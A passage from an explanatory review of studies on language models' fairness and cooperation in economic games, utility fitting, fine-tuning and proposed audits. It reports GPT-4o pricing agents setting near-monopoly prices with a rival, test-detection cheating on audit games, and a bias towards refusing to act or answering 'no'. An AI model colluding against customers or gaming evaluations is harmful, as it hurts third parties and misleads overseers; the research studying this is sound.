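The wording also strongly affected offers. When Llama 4 Scout advised the player dividing the money, it recommended offering about 1 percent, but when it took the player's role, it offered about 45 percent. Cook and colleagues then disguised the game as a currency trade, in which a trader decides how large a discount to offer an institutional buyer. Offers shifted towards zero, and those of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. This is not necessarily inconsistent, since few people think that a trader owes a bank half of a position, and people are also less generous to distant strangers.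 But a designer who predicted the model's offers in the currency trade from its fairness in the original game would have been badly wrong.

The amount at stake made little difference in these experiments. However, in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that models' choices in the ultimatum game depended on both the stakes and whether the opponent was a person or an AI. Some choices maximised the model's payoff, and others resembled people's. In a third pattern, which Araujo and Uhlig call an altruistic mode, models gave away unusually large shares.

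### A preference for doing nothing

*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, usually endorsing inaction when breaking a moral rule would do more good than harm.

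A second experiment, with 474 people, replicated the omission bias. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, were biased towards answering "no", whatever the question. Such a model answers "no" both when asked whether to act and when asked whether to refrain, so its advice depends on how the user phrases the request. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

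Comparing models before and after fine-tuning suggested that the biases came mainly from turning the models into chatbots, not from the human text they had learned from. Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggested that omission bias might make an AI safer. Developers may already have introduced a version of this bias by accident, but a bias that disappears when the phrasing changes offers little protection.

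### Cooperation in GPT-4o and in reasoning models

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first released in 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o play three games that 112 people had already played for an earlier experiment. The first was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The second was a trust game, in which one player invests and the other can return part of the proceeds or keep everything. The third was an ultimatum game with only two possible offers. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and the model played all eighteen versions 50 times, with no memory from one to the next.

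The table shows how often each player cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Player | Moving first | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, instructions rewritten for a model | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, original human instructions | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, told to be purely self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 1% | 0% |
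| o4-mini | 2% | 1% | 0% |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, although its rewritten instructions were to choose what it thought would maximise its points. It also responded much less to the payoffs. In one version of the game, if the first mover cooperated, the second mover could get 90 points by defecting or 45 by cooperating. Fifteen percent of people cooperated, while GPT-4o cooperated in 90 percent of its runs.

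Lu and colleagues describe the results as robust to the choice of instructions. This is true of the overall tendency to cooperate, but not of the response to a defector. GPT-4o almost always defected in return under one set of instructions and almost always let the defector exploit it under the other.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering, behaved much like agents that maximise only their own payoff. They hardly ever cooperated, and they accepted every unequal offer in the ultimatum game. But the reasoning versions of Phi 4 still gave away a substantial share in Cook and colleagues' game, so reasoning does not reliably remove the bias. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ so much that a newer model may not resemble any of them.

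### Fitting a utility with a moral term

To summarise the choices, Lu and colleagues fitted a utility function that adds a moral consideration to inequity aversion:

U_i = (1 − κ) x_i + κ x_i* − α max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i* is the payoff player i would get if its partner followed the same strategy. The weight κ (kappa) on this payoff represents a rough version of Kant's principle that people should act only as they could want everyone to act. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull call a player who combines this concern with self-interest *homo moralis*. If α and β are zero and κ is above 0.5, such a player cooperates in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma whatever its partner does, because both players get −1 if they both cooperate and −2 if they both defect.

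For GPT-4o, the fit gave an α of 0.04, a β of 0.61 and a κ of 0.05, compared with 0.16, 0.24 and 0.10 for people. The high β follows from choices like the one above. A player who gives up 45 points to avoid being 80 points ahead must have a β of at least 45/80, or 0.56, if nothing else influences the choice.

The fit misses some of what GPT-4o did. When a proposer offered it 15 points out of 100, it could accept them or reject the offer and get 10. With an α of only 0.04, accepting is clearly better. People accepted 81 percent of the time, but GPT-4o accepted in 54 percent of runs, compared with 96 percent when the offer was 20.

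### Training on computed choices

Prompting GPT-4o to be self-interested or moral did not make it respond to payoffs as those preferences would require, so Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it instead. For each of two target preferences, they generated 400 versions of the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs and used the utility function to calculate the best strategy. They then trained GPT-4o to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. One target was pure self-interest, with all three weights at zero, and the other was *homo moralis* with κ at 0.5.

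The calculations assumed that partners behave as people had in the earlier experiment. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 81 each, mutual defection pays 38 each, and one-sided defection pays 90 to the defector and 34 to the cooperator. A selfish second mover always defects. A selfish first mover who expects 28 percent of partners to return cooperation, and 11 percent to cooperate even with a defector, averages 47.2 by cooperating (0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34) and 43.7 by defecting (0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38). The correct answer is therefore to cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second. Lu and colleagues chose 80 percent of the examples so that other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion, would lead to a different answer.

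The fine-tuned self-interested model never cooperated as second mover, whereas the Kantian one cooperated 89 percent of the time when the first mover cooperated and 6 percent of the time when the first mover defected. Refitting the utility function measures how close each model came to its target.

| Model | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested model (target: 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
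| Kantian model (target: 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The Kantian weight ended up close to its target, but the self-interested model still looks about as averse to being ahead as the average person, and its κ moved away from zero. In the ultimatum game, which was not in the training data, the model rejected every offer of 15 points and took 10 instead, which no own-payoff maximiser would do. It also cooperated every time it moved first in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when its stated expectations made defecting the better choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was the right answer.

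### Prices, cars and safety tests

The researchers next had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium price is 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and said that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

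| Pair of agents | Long-run profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Kantian | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The agents that cooperated most in the Prisoner's Dilemma also charged customers the highest prices. GPT-4o also cooperated with its competitor, setting prices close to the monopoly level under the first prompt. Building cooperation into an agent can therefore harm people outside the game, such as customers.

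Lu and colleagues interpret the Kantian agents' low prices as consistent with their moral preference, but the agents' utility function implies higher prices. If both firms follow the same strategy, each earns most at the monopoly price, so giving weight to what would happen if the other firm did the same pushes prices up. With κ at 0.5, the equilibrium price in the one-round game is about 1.71, well above the selfish price. The utility function does not include customers' interests. Fine-tuning clearly changed how the agents set prices, but it did not make them follow this utility function in the market.

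The driving dilemmas show a similar gap. In the first, a car must either swerve and kill its passenger or stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. All three models judged swerving the moral choice every time, while 74 to 79 percent of people did. GPT-4o favoured acting here, so the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found does not extend to every dilemma.

The second dilemma involved 20 pedestrians and asked how likely the respondent was to buy each kind of car, on a scale of 0 to 100. The Kantian model's score for the car that saves the most lives was about 66 whether a relative or a colleague was also on board. The self-interested model's score for that car fell from 87.5 with a colleague to 20 with a relative, which seems consistent with self-interest. However, with a relative on board it gave a car that protects its passengers a score of 0, compared with 46 from people,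 although a selfish passenger would want that protection.

Fine-tuning improved most scores on standard safety tests. On StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model can be tricked into giving harmful help, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.84, close to the 0.88 of OpenAI's o1. On XSTest, the model answered 96 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so it had not simply begun refusing more questions. It scored 0.97 on both parts of a social-bias test, and its factual accuracy hardly changed.

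Surprisingly, fine-tuning on 400 payoff calculations made the model harder to trick, and the reason is unclear from the results. Either the moral content or the practice at reasoning step by step before answering may have helped. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on 400 unrelated worked problems would help separate these explanations.

### Moral rewards instead of worked answers

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned a small version of Google's Gemma 2 with intrinsic rewards, as was done with most of the simulated agents in earlier sections. The model learned by reinforcement learning while playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, without anyone calculating the right move in advance.

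One reward, representing rule-based ethics, penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had cooperated on the previous move. Another, representing ethics that judges acts by their consequences, was the sum of both players' payoffs. The first did not penalise the model for defecting against a partner who had just defected, whereas the second favoured cooperation even with a partner who always defected.

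The models learned the strategies their rewards encouraged. A moral reward could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training, and some of the learned strategies carried over to other simple games. Tennant and colleagues argue that such rewards are more transparent than human ratings, which leave the values implicit. A developer can read the rule in the reward, but the model may have learned only a habit that satisfies the rule in these games.

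### Auditing agents by their estimated utility

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose turning this kind of measurement into an audit. An accredited evaluator would get controlled access to a model, have it play games relevant to its intended use, and estimate its weights on self-interest, inequality and moral rules. For example, a pricing agent would face repeated price competition, and an agent that manages other people's money would play trust games. The evaluator would then check whether the estimates predict behaviour in situations not used to produce them. The developer would not have to publish its code or training data.

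A certificate would cover only one version of the model with a specific prompt, set of tools and use, and would lapse if any of these changed. Developers who passed could get some legal protection, such as a presumption that they had not been negligent if the model later caused harm. In a stricter version, developers of high-impact systems would have to buy insurance, and insurers would require the tests.

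A developer could cheat by adding a component that recognises the standard games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues would counter this by varying the payoffs and descriptions, and by treating deliberate test detection as the law treats devices that cheat on car emissions tests. They add that playing fairly regardless of the payoffs is a sign of cheating. Checking for this would catch a crude cheat, but it could also flag honest developers, because GPT-4o behaved in much the same way without anyone trying to cheat.

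Measurement may be the harder problem. Chen and colleagues cite the 2025 version of the GPT-4o study, give an α of 0.18, and conclude that the model's envy is close to human levels. The 2026 version gives an α of 0.04, less than a quarter of the human figure. If a certificate depended on that number, the model might pass under one version and fail under the other. An audit would need to report how much its estimates change when the instructions change, and to include disguised games like the currency trade.

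### Imperfectly fair agents and people

Most of the games above involved no live human partner. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, first released in 2024, Wang, Song and colleagues tested how people respond to language-model agents with different motives. People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. In a preregistered experiment, 1,152 participants played a social dilemma with a partner they could message beforehand, and they knew when that partner was an AI.

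The selfish agents pursued only their own interest, the cooperative agents tried to help their human partner, and the fair agents balanced their own interest against the common interest, with slightly more weight on their own. All three kinds persuaded people to agree to cooperate, but only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as people cooperated with each other.

The selfish agents' failure is easy to understand, but the cooperative agents' failure is more informative, because someone who dislikes being ahead should be glad to cooperate with a reliable partner. Perhaps people mind getting ahead of a machine less than getting ahead of a person, and so see an agent that always helps as something to take advantage of. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, as the human players did, but participants still came to see cooperating with them as the norm and rated them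 well for trustworthiness and intelligence.

This evidence supports giving an agent some regard for its own payoff when it has to work with people. It is weaker support for any particular formula, because the agents got their motives from written instructions and nobody varied the weights to find the best balance. It also doesn't show that breaking promises helped. An agent that weighed both sides' interests and kept its promises would be a useful comparison, and a developer would have good reasons to prefer it.

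### What a fitted utility describes

Fitting a utility function to a model's choices always produces numbers, even if nothing in the model corresponds to them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their estimates as a summary of behaviour within an assumed formula, not as the model's true preferences. GPT-4o's β of 0.61 could reflect an aversion to being ahead or, as they suspect, a fixed rule to cooperate whenever possible. Increasing the sacrifice required to cooperate could distinguish the two, because a model with a β of 0.61 would defect once the sacrifice was large enough, while a model following the fixed rule would continue to cooperate.

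A model's internal activity can provide another kind of evidence. Cook and colleagues recorded this activity in several models on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they called the model rational or fair. They then added the difference in activity, at varying strengths, to the model's activity while it played. Pushing towards rationality lowered offers, and pushing towards fairness raised them. Even Gemma 3 moved towards an equal split when the push was extreme. The prompt pairs all described the currency trade, but the effect also appeared in the ordinary dictator game.

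So these models contain something related to fairness that affects what they offer. It could be an objective or a representation, activated by the prompt, of how a fair person would answer. Either would produce the same offers in a dictator game. They differ in what the model would do to protect its fairness from change, which neither the fitted weights nor the steering experiment tests.
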